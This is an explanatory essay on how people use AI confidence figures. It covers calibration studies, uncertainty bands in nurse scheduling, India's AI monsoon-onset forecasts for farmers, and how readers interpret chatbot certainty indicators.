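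A fourth group provides a closer measure of that. People in this group saw the same sort of misleading cards as the badly aligned group, but the researchers recalculated the AI's figure for each level of the person's own confidence. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and people ended on the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The researchers expect a larger gain from a finer adjustment with more data. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn the best policy more efficiently. So far, though, correcting the number has helped much less than giving people evidence the AI doesn't have.

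### When the figure is wrong

Not all confidence figures are as well calibrated as those in the income experiment and the card game. In the data on four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed, the model's confidence about incomes differed from the observed frequency by about 11 percentage points on average. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their neural network's raw confidence scores, which were poorly calibrated, before showing them to anyone. People's confidence in their own judgement is often miscalibrated too, and *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) warns that miscalibration in either the model or the person can undermine joint decisions.

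People will follow a confidence figure even when it has no relation to accuracy. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict of "true" or "false", a percentage for its certainty, and two documents they could open, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that half of both the high-certainty and the low-certainty verdicts were right. Even so, people used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

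The percentage was also easy to misread. For a claim that windmills never generate the energy it takes to build them, participants saw the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. The researchers had calculated this figure from how evenly the model's scores were spread, so it was not the chance that the verdict was right. Anyone who read it that way would have had reason to answer "True" instead.

Participants caught many mistakes, following 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The documents probably helped them do this, since the certainty figure couldn't have.

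Users probably won't notice soon that a confidence figure is wrong, because a handful of outcomes is weak evidence of calibration. If an app shows 90% on answers that are right only 70% of the time, about 15% of its users will still see nine or ten right answers in their first ten. Many users never learn the outcomes. A company that records thousands of outcomes could easily detect the error, so it shouldn't leave the checking to its customers.

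People may also draw the wrong lesson from bad results. *As Confidence Aligns* cites research in which a less accurate AI led people to make more mistakes, and the negative feedback lowered their confidence in themselves.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated confidence figures than with calibrated ones. Exaggerated figures may offset some people's tendency to put too little weight on advice, but they would mislead anyone who takes them literally.

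### Uncertainty on a nurse rota

A hospital ward manager needs to know how many nurses a shift will require, and a forecast of that number comes with a range, not a single percentage. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested whether hospital staff can use such ranges. Their prototype forecasts demand for care and the number of unplanned absences for each shift over the next 30 days.

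Sixteen people at one hospital tried the forecast display. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers who draw up rotas, and four were registered nurses. They saw one version with the forecast as a dark line and another that added a lighter band for the 95% prediction interval. Some saw the plain line first and others saw the band first. An information button explained that a wider band means a less certain forecast. A third version, always shown last, also let people compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit their questions, so the study tested whether people could read the bands, not whether the forecasts were well calibrated.

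The scores in the table run from 0 to 1. A person scores 1 by naming all the right days and no others.

| Display | Days that need action | Days with the least certain absences | Days with the most certain care demand | Confidence in own decisions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 0.96 | – | – | 5.00 |
| Line and band | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 3.94 |
| Line, band and past forecasts | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4.44 |

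Staff could easily tell when a shift needed more or fewer nurses, but they struggled with the bands. To judge how uncertain a forecast was, many looked at the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width. People made this mistake even after reading the explanation. Suppose the forecast for Monday is 14 nurses, with a band from 13 to 15, and the forecast for Tuesday is 10, with a band from 6 to 14. Monday's band reaches the highest point, but Tuesday's forecast is much less certain because its band is wider.

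Adding the band also reduced people's confidence in their decisions by about a point. A planner should be less sure when a forecast is uncertain, so the drop might be a good thing. But most of these planners seem to have misread the band, and their confidence was unrelated to how well they answered the questions.

Even people who understood the bands did not always know what to do with them. "What do I do with the uncertainty??" one participant asked. Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest putting this kind of advice in the display. With a note such as "Tuesday is hard to predict, so keep one nurse on call", the manager would not have to interpret a band, although the researchers haven't tested such a note.

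### Reasons in place of checking

The prototype also suggested six changes to a rota, such as giving a nurse a day off. In one version, each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Most people who discussed the reasons liked them, but participants accepted about the same number of suggestions with reasons (4.5 of the six) as without (4.4).

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked. When reasons were on the screen, the typical share of viewing time spent on the rota fell from 71% to 64%, while the share spent on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people used the reasons as a substitute for checking the rota. This may be right, but reading extra text also lowers the share of time left for everything else. The average time spent on the rota did fall, from 124 to 104 seconds, but with 16 people this difference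 was not reliable.

The fact-checking experiment gives a clearer sign, because Warren and colleagues recorded whether people opened the documents. They divided participants into three groups. One saw only the certainty figure, another also read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The researchers expected reasons for the uncertainty to make people more alert to mistakes.

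| | Figure only | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

People who received either kind of reason checked the documents less. This did no obvious harm, since the groups did not reliably differ in how often they used right or wrong verdicts. The reasons quoted or summarised the documents, so people may have been able to check a verdict without opening them.

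Explaining the model's uncertainty therefore had no proven advantage over explaining its verdict. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. In the windmill case, the explanation listed one passage that raised the model's certainty and two that lowered it, and the reader had to work out what this meant for the claim. It's hard to see what a person should do differently after reading that, except open the documents.

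### Puzzles and logic questions

The best kind of help may depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues compared several kinds of help on two tasks in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). In each task, the model was right on six of ten items, and every group had 20 people.

The first task used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. People solved 24.6% of these alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the model's answer. Adding written reasons, a heat map or the model's probability for each possible answer made no reliable difference. The group shown probabilities had the highest score and was also the most likely to find the right answer when the model was wrong. It did so in 37.5% of those cases, compared with 16.2% for the group shown written reasons, though this difference could be due to chance.

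People could have made better use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues later applied a simple rule to the existing answers: use the model's answer if its top probability is well ahead of the next one, and otherwise keep the person's answer. The rule would have given the right answer to 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with the 60.5% that the same people solved. It still needs a test with new people, but the result suggests that software could sometimes apply a confidence figure for people instead of asking them to interpret it.

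The results were very different on LSAT questions, where the written reasons came from ChatGPT-5.

| What people saw with the answer | Overall accuracy | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Reasons from an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Reasons from the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

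Someone who always copied the model would have scored 60%, and only the group shown the model's reasons beat that. That group followed right answers more often and also corrected more of the wrong ones, whereas in most of the earlier experiments, reasons that made people follow good advice also made them follow bad advice.

Reasons may have worked here because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare each step of an argument with the text and may discover where it fails. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. This idea fits the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made mistakes easy to see, but Cohen and colleagues did not test it. It also doesn't explain why the AI's reasons did so much better than the expert's, which came from Bansal and colleagues' materials. The AI's reasons may have been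 more detailed, or they may have revealed more about the other options. Each group had 20 people, so other researchers should repeat the result before anyone designs a product around it.

### Across hundreds of experiments

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 of a standard deviation higher than people working alone. But they scored 0.23 of a standard deviation lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its output significantly changed performance.

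That comparison is between different experiments, not between people randomly assigned to see a figure or not. A meta-analysis can also find an average effect close to zero because opposite effects cancel out, for example if explanations help people with logic questions but harm them on apartment prices. So the result is a good reason not to expect much from a confidence figure in general, but it doesn't rule out a benefit in a particular setting.

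Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy it. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This agrees with the income experiment, in which people knew too little themselves to benefit from a low confidence figure.

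Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern is similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53 of a standard deviation) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35). They report no result for confidence figures.

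This time, experiments with explanations did show larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers treat this as exploratory because they tested many overlapping features of the experiments. Today's language models may write more useful explanations than the heat maps and word highlights of earlier studies. But the gains were also larger where the AI was better than the people it was helping. In those cases, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their average accuracy, even if it also makes them accept more of its mistakes.

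## Monsoon forecasts for farmers: choosing which probability to send

A farmer who misjudges the start of the monsoon, India's main rainy season, can lose a field of seed, while most people in the experiments on confidence figures risked a few cents on each answer. In 2025 the Indian government sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of when lasting rains would reach their area. The team behind the programme had to choose which event to forecast and whether to send a probability, a date or an instruction.

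A farmer who sows soon after the rains begin usually gets a longer growing season and a larger harvest. But if a dry spell follows a few wet days, the seeds may not germinate, and the farmer loses the money spent on them.

### Forecasts by text message

The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent the forecasts through its own text-message system. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, a report of a minister's written reply to parliament, puts the number of recipients at 38,845,214. They lived in 13 states, and the messages were in Hindi, Odia, Marathi, Bangla and Punjabi. The forecasts covered up to four weeks ahead, with weekly updates. The state of Odisha also sent recorded voice messages to about a million farmers. According to Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025),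 sending the messages cost less than half a US cent per farmer.

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI weather models and a conventional one on past monsoons to choose which to use. No model was best in every region and on every measure, and the models were generally overconfident.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that blends two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rain-gauge records. For each area, roughly 200 km across, the blended model estimates the chance that the rains will start in the first, second, third or fourth week, or later. It weights each source by how well that source has predicted past seasons that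 far ahead, so an AI model's rainfall forecast can count for more than the historical record next week and for less four weeks ahead. This weighting also calibrates the probabilities, which stayed well calibrated when the researchers tested them on years they had left out.

The 2025 season was an unusual test of the forecasts. The monsoon reached the southern mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and news reports led many people to expect early rains everywhere. Then, on 29 May, it stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts had predicted this pause. That is impressive, but it counts as one success rather than millions because the whole region shared one weather pattern.

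The messages were less well timed. In seven of the 28 areas that were sent forecasts, lasting rains had already begun, by the researchers' definition, before the first message. In five more, a message arrived one to three days after the rains began. The ministry kept sending forecasts until the India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, had declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of the area, and the IMD uses different criteria from the researchers. Aitken and colleagues exclude these late forecasts from their accuracy figures. That is reasonable for judging the model, but some farmers were still sent probabilities for the start of rains that had already begun.

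### Why the start of the rains and not the total

Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes a 2024 pilot that sent 8.6 million farmers a forecast of the season's total rainfall. Another forecast, of when the rains would start, went to 0.85 million farmers in the state of Telangana. The 2025 programme sent only the forecast of when the rains would start.

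Even a perfect forecast of total seasonal rainfall doesn't tell a farmer when to sow. Two seasons might each bring 800 mm of rain, with the rains starting on 10 June in one and on 5 July in the other.

The monsoon's start date also affects the harvest, separately from total rainfall. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) analysed Indian crop yields from 1997 to 2022. After accounting for total rainfall, they found that rice yields were 1% to 1.7% lower and cotton yields 2.6% to 4.3% lower when the rains came about a week and a half later than usual. A comparable change in total rainfall had about the same effect.

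The existing forecasts were also of little use for sowing. Burlig and colleagues cite research finding that, in much of the country, the IMD's forecast of total rainfall had no correlation with the rain that fell. The IMD forecasts a start date only for Kerala, at the southern tip of India, and that date is almost no help in predicting when the rains will start elsewhere. In 2025, anyone who relied on the early arrival in Kerala would have expected the rains far too soon.

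### A start that lasts

"The start of the rains" can still mean several things. Aitken and colleagues define it as the first five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical one in that area and isn't followed by a ten-day dry spell within 30 days. They also count only rains that begin after the monsoon has reached Kerala, because focus groups showed that farmers generally didn't regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, even when it met the technical definition.

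The condition about dry spells greatly lowers the probability. Suppose there is a 75% chance of five wet days next week, but at this time of year a dry spell follows four in ten such wet spells. The chance that lasting rains begin next week is then only 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%. A farmer who needs to be 70% sure before sowing would sow if she received the 75% figure and wait if she received the 45% figure. Both could be perfectly calibrated, but she needs the second because her crop's survival depends on whether the rains last.

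Current AI models can't forecast this event directly, because ruling out a dry spell after a start 30 days away would require a 60-day rainfall forecast. Instead, the blended model gives less weight to a predicted wet spell on dates when false starts have been common.

### Two farms and one forecast

How sure a farmer needs to be depends on what she could gain and lose. Suppose she can sow now or wait. If she sows now and the rains hold, she gains G compared with waiting. If the rains fail, she loses L. If p is the chance that they hold, sowing now pays on average when

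p × G > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L ÷ (G + L)

The right-hand side is her decision threshold. The table gives it for two invented farms, along with the average result of sowing when the chance is 55%.

| Farm | Gain if the rains hold | Loss if they fail | Threshold | Average result of sowing at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with cheap seed | ₹6,000 | ₹4,000 | 40% | Gain of ₹1,500 |
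| B, with costly seed bought on credit | ₹6,000 | ₹14,000 | 70% | Loss of ₹3,000 |

Farm A should sow and farm B should wait. Farm B would lose ₹3,000 on average if the ministry told both to sow, and farm A would give up ₹1,500 if it told both to wait. The ministry can't send each farm the right instruction because it doesn't know which farmers have loans, irrigation, drought-tolerant seed or another family income.

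Aitken and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the probabilities are calibrated, no farmer does worse on average with them than with a yes-or-no forecast based on them. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. A farmer who knows that the chance is 55% can always act as if she had heard only "rains likely", but she couldn't work out the 55% from "rains likely" alone.

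The proof assumes that farmers understand the probability and choose well once they have it. The threshold also treats every rupee as equally important. A farmer who would have to sell land after a failed sowing should want better odds than the threshold.

### Allowing for what the farmer already knows

A forecast can make a farmer worse off if it ignores something she can see for herself. In one area at about 18° north, historical records give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. That figure is low because in most years they have already started. If they haven't started by then, the chance is 42%. The second figure is the first divided by the share of years in which the rains start after 26 June, which must be about 21%.

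Farm A's owner, whose threshold is 40%, would wait if she took the 9% at face value, but the better figure is just high enough for her to sow. Aitken and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should send farmers a forecast unless it beats this updated historical estimate. On their own, the AI models failed that test beyond a week ahead. The blended model passed, with a Brier score about 15% better than the updated estimate's for the coming week and a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead.

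This standard is stricter than the usual one, which compares a forecast with the average start date. By late June, a model could easily beat the average date just by using the fact that it hasn't rained yet, which every farmer already knows.

### Putting the odds into words

Precision Development, a nonprofit that runs phone services for small farmers, led the design of the messages. It used focus groups and A/B tests, which compare how different groups respond to different wordings. Precision Development (2025) describes several rounds of testing to make sure farmers understood the messages and could act on them, but doesn't report which wordings they misread. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* adds that farmers liked knowing the odds that a forecast would be right.

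Burlig and colleagues give the full wording of an earlier forecast, which interviewers read to farmers in Telangana in 2022. Farmers first heard that in 37 of the past 50 years the forecast "has been within one week of the actual start of the rains", and that it had been right in all of the past ten years. Those who bought it were then told that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, that a dry spell was likely from 20 to 29 June, and that continuous rain would follow. The message also named the *karte*, a local period of about two weeks, for each stage.

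This message is good in that it warns of the false start, uses a familiar calendar and says that the forecast is sometimes wrong. But its two track records suggest very different levels of confidence. A farmer who remembers "37 of 50" will think the forecast is right about three times in four, while one who remembers "all of the past ten" may treat it as certain. If the true rate were 74%, ten successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the method may have improved. However, the researchers describe the ten-year record as backcasting, or applying a method to past years, which is usually easier than forecasting the future. A farmer with a threshold of 80% would need a probability for the coming season, and neither record provides one.

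A forecaster could present such a probability by distributing ten beans among the *kartes*. In the same study, interviewers asked farmers to do this to show when they thought the rains would come. The study used the beans only to measure beliefs.

### What the surveys can show

After the 2025 messages went out, government call centres phoned farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. IANS reports that 31–52% had adjusted their planting decisions, mainly by changing when they prepared the land and sowed. Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* lists 7,275 farmers selected for the sample in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar.

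These figures are weak evidence that the forecasts changed what farmers did. The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their plans every year as the weather develops. People may also be inclined to tell a government caller that a government service was useful. The surveys covered only two of the 13 states, so the percentages may not hold for all 38 million farmers.

Farmers' answers about whether a forecast was useful can be poor evidence of its quality. In phone surveys after the pilot's 2024 season, 90% of farmers said the forecasts had been useful for planting decisions. But if the people surveyed resembled the recipients as a whole, about nine in ten of them had received the total-rainfall forecast, which has performed poorly in much of the country.

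Aitken and colleagues justify counting changed decisions by arguing that if a forecast is calibrated and includes what farmers already know, anyone who changes a decision because of it must expect to do better. The number who change is then a minimum for the number who benefit. But a farmer who misreads a 30% chance as a promise of rain will also change her plans, so the count is informative only alongside a test of whether farmers understood the message.

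A randomised trial in Odisha includes such a test. All the farmers live in areas that received text messages, and farmers in 57 randomly chosen areas also received voice calls. *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) lists understanding of probability among the outcomes, along with crop choice and planting dates. Since both groups could receive the texts, the trial can measure the benefit of adding a call but not the benefit of the forecast itself.

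The programme may not need to help farmers much to be worth its cost. Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on it, estimates that such forecasts earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. The Innovation Commission puts the total cost at about $0.027 per farmer, so his estimate requires an average gain of only about $2.70. Four earlier trials of weather forecasts found gains of $5 to $141. However, these trials tested other services, three of them in other countries, and Kremer co-founded Precision Development.

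### Good news for some farmers and bad news for others

The best evidence that farmers act on a forecast of the monsoon's start comes from the 2022 trial in Telangana. The forecast came from a statistical method developed at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, not from the later AI blend, and farmers heard it about 40 days before the rains. Burlig and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. Farmers in 100 villages could buy the forecast, at prices low enough that over 85% did. Another 100 villages received nothing, and farmers in the remaining 50 could buy insurance against a late monsoon.

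The forecast correctly predicted an average start to the monsoon. After the forecast, farmers in villages that received it expected a start date about 26% closer to the predicted one than farmers in the comparison villages did. They had combined the forecast with their own view instead of adopting it outright.

What farmers did after receiving the forecast depended on what they had expected beforehand. The table compares them with farmers in the comparison villages who had similar expectations.

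| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast meant | Land cultivated | Spending on the farm | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | A worse season than expected | −22% | −10%* | −25% |
| An average monsoon | No news | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| A late monsoon | A better season than expected | +21%* | +31% | +22%* |

The changes marked with an asterisk are not statistically reliable on their own. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon were also 33% more likely to plant cash crops such as cotton, which suffer more than rice when the rains are late.

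Averaging over all farmers could easily have shown no effect from the forecast, because the increases and decreases would have roughly cancelled out. The researchers had planned to compare two groups, early and late, but used three because about 40% of farmers expected the rains within the forecast dates. A separate analysis that doesn't depend on how they grouped the farmers gave similar results.

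Insurance led farmers who expected an early monsoon to invest more, whereas the forecast would have given them a reason to invest less. The insurance protected them against a bad season but gave them no information about whether one was coming.

It is less clear whether the forecast made farmers richer. Those who cut back earned about $400 (40%) less from farming, though this could be due to chance. Those who expanded earned no more than their counterparts, possibly because floods in July destroyed many of their more valuable crops. Among all farmers offered the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%, and a combined index of well-being rose slightly.

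Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits can't settle the matter, because a good forecast may lead a cautious farmer to accept a lower average income in return for less risk. In their example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which comes one year in ten. With insurance, she would have 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. They measure her well-being by the square root of her income, so a loss matters more when she has less. Without a forecast, she is better off uninsured, with an average well-being of 9.0 rather than 8.5. If a forecast warns her one year in five, a drought follows half of the warnings, and she buys insurance only after a warning, her average income falls from 90 to 89.7 but her average well-being rises from 9.0 to 9.3.

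The argument is sound, but it makes the benefits of a forecast hard to disprove. If researchers treat changed decisions as evidence that the forecast helped, but don't treat lower profits as evidence that it hurt, hardly any result from a single season could show that it did harm. They would need to follow farmers through many seasons, including some in which the forecast was wrong.

### The weak monsoon of 2026

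In 2026 the IMD introduced its own AI forecast of the monsoon's arrival. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that it covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in mainly rain-fed parts of 15 states and one union territory. It gives probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. A block is far smaller than the areas in the 2025 forecasts, so the new forecast should fit an individual farm better if it is equally accurate. The government planned to send the forecasts to farmers through its digital agriculture platforms. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes using WhatsApp to send text, voice notes and images. The voice notes and images should help people who can't read a text message.

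Farmers could also hear two other official forecasts that year, one of them for the season's total rainfall. IANS's *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon* (2026) reports that in April the IMD predicted 92% of the long-term average, and later lowered this to 90%. It expected El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that tends to weaken the monsoon, though only seven of the 16 El Niño years since 1950 had below-normal rain. Sangomla's *Monsoon 2026 has arrived* (2026) reports that in early June the IMD put the chance of a deficient season at 60%.

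The other, the Kerala start date, was badly wrong. The IMD forecast 26 May, plus or minus four days. Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026) notes that the rains came about five days after that margin had passed. A date with a margin looks precise but doesn't show how often the rains fall outside the margin. A forecast that gave a 15% chance of a June start would have given a cautious farmer some warning.

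The monsoon then stalled, as it had in 2025. By mid-June, rainfall was 38% below normal nationally and 62% below normal in central India. *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026) reports fears of delayed sowing. A forecast of "90% of average" for the whole season is a poor guide to sowing, because it may prove right even if a farmer in central India has no rain in the weeks when she needs it.

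The Kerala error isn't evidence against the block forecasts, which are separate. No public evaluation of the block forecasts seems to have appeared, so we can't tell whether they predicted the June stall. Many farmers still seem to have lacked good local information. In July, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, listed weak local advisories among the problems facing small farmers and called for field-level decision tools.

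### Odds or advice

Many people would say that farmers need the advice such tools would give. A probability is useless to someone who doesn't understand it, and the nurse managers showed that even people who understand uncertainty may not know what to do with it. Aitken and colleagues accept that understanding varies with wording and context.

Experiments on road salting suggest that lay people can use weather probabilities. In a 2012 paper by the psychologists Joslyn and LeClerc, people played a manager deciding whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze overnight. Everyone saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, and some also saw the chance of freezing. Those who saw the chance trusted the forecast more and made better decisions, salting more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't.

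The forecast temperature alone can mislead. Suppose salting costs $1,000 and frozen roads cost $6,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. A forecast low of 1°C suggests that the roads will stay clear, but the chance of freezing might be 30%, which is high enough to justify salting.

In a later experiment, published in 2015, the same psychologists gave people advice on whether to salt roads. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not reliably make people follow the advice more. Adding the probability of frost did, and it also improved their decisions. People may forgive a false alarm more readily if they knew that the chance of frost was only 30%. But the participants also knew exactly what each mistake would cost and made the same decision many times, while a farmer sows once or twice a season and has to estimate her own gains and losses.

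Good evidence supports sending advice too. The Innovation Commission cites a trial in Odisha in which weather-based digital advice raised farmers' profits by $4.50 to $13 on average, and by $30 to $47 in areas with too much rain. In Bangladesh, weather-based alerts about a potato disease raised yields by 7%. Neither trial compared advice with a probability, so they don't show that advice is better. More information doesn't always help. In Maharashtra, farmers who received weather forecasts by text message did not change what they did, possibly because the forecasts were lost among up to a hundred messages a month about prices and crops.

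Advice works best when nearly everyone should do the same thing. If heavy rain is almost certain tomorrow, few farmers should spray pesticide today, so a message can simply tell farmers not to. Sowing is harder because farms A and B need opposite advice on the same day. The India Meteorological Department (2026) describes two digital tools, launched in January 2026, that turn local weather data into recommendations on sowing, irrigation and harvesting. The tools can account for a village's weather, but weather data don't include a farmer's debts and savings.

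A message could contain both: "There is a 55% chance that lasting rains will start this week. If you can afford to sow again, sow now. If losing this seed would put you in debt, wait until the chance is at least 70%." The farmer gets a clear instruction without calculating anything, and she uses what the ministry doesn't know, which is whether she can afford to lose the seed. The 70% threshold would only be right for farms like B, so the ministry would have to work out typical gains and losses for each crop and region, then test whether farmers recognise which sentence applies to them.

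## Chatbot answers: how people read stated certainty

A monsoon forecast gives the chance of one event, defined in advance. A chatbot's reply to a question about a blood-pressure drug might include a starting dose, a maximum dose, several side effects and advice on when to call a doctor. Some of these claims can be right while others are wrong, but the reader sees them all in the same fluent prose.

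Suppose a reply contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. On average, 95% of the claims are right, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A chatbot could truthfully show either figure, but the reader couldn't tell from either one which claim to check.

### Where the figure comes from

A classifier such as the income model gives a score to every answer on a fixed list. A chatbot has no such list, so its developers have to get a confidence figure in another way.

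People can ask a chatbot how likely its answer is to be right. This is easy to do with any chatbot, but the model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and models often give high numbers even when their answers are wrong.

They can also use the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote. These probabilities depend on how the answer could be worded as well as on the facts. For example, a model may split the probability between "begin" and "start" even when there is no doubt about the dose.

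The third method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree in meaning. This takes more computation, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

A model's measured confidence can depend heavily on the method used to measure it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a game in which an AI had to pick the puzzle piece that a person described. Its average confidence, measured from token probabilities, was 97%, but it picked the right piece only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 44 percentage points to 15.

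Most users see none of these figures and have to judge an answer's reliability from its wording, which is a poor guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in a test of language models contained no hedge, such as "I'm not sure". Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64%, but 40% of unhedged answers were wrong too.

### Four readings of one percentage

A chatbot could mark each reply with a sign of how much to trust it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such signs, which they call factuality indicators, among Americans who already used chatbots.

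They first interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who looked at mock-ups of a conversation about a medicine's side effects. In each mock-up, the chatbot had high confidence in one reply and low confidence in the next. The researchers showed four designs:

- a label for high or low confidence
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a label with an arrow that opened further detail
- wording within the reply, such as "reliable sources agree" or "I can't confirm this information"

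Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague unless the chatbot explains what it represents and how it was calculated. People in the interviews understood the percentage in at least four ways, which supports this objection. The second column of the table is an inference about what each reading would lead someone to do.

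| What "85%" might mean | What the reader might do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if a mistake would be costly |
| 85% of the answer is right | Look for the part that is wrong |
| 85% of the answer is faithful to its source | Ask whether the source is any good |
| The chatbot has already checked the answer | Not check it at all |

Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview. The last interpretation is the most dangerous, because people who hold it treat a high figure as a reason to stop checking.

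The researchers also surveyed 1,000 adults. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident. But asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the least common ways they checked a reply. They more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave.

### A label that moved opinion as much as the truth did

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some replies were wrong. One said to water the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

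Each screenshot had a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator. Both right and wrong replies appeared with high and low confidence, so readers could not use the indicator to tell which replies were right.

People rated the accuracy of correct replies at 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect ones at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, ratings were 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The indicator was uninformative, but it affected ratings about as much as whether the reply was correct.

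In the experiment, people put the least trust in replies that showed percentages, the format the interviewees had preferred. They trusted replies with a simple label or source icons slightly more, by around an eighth of a standard deviation. The ratings were often no different from those of people who saw no indicator.

Once the researchers revealed whether each reply was right, the differences in trust between the designs disappeared. In the groups with a confidence indicator, trust rose by about half a point after a right reply and fell by 1.4 points after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators, because people judge a confident mistake especially harshly. Cautious indicators would protect a chatbot's reputation, but readers would soon learn nothing from a warning that appeared on nearly every reply.

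Participants saw a single screenshot and didn't have to act on it. The experiment therefore shows how indicators affect first impressions, but provides little evidence about whether they improve decisions.

### Longer answers inspire more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers, calculated from token probabilities, with people's estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, along with the model's explanation but not its confidence figure.

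When one right answer and one wrong answer were compared at random, the models' own confidence figures were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' figures therefore held useful information that their prose didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

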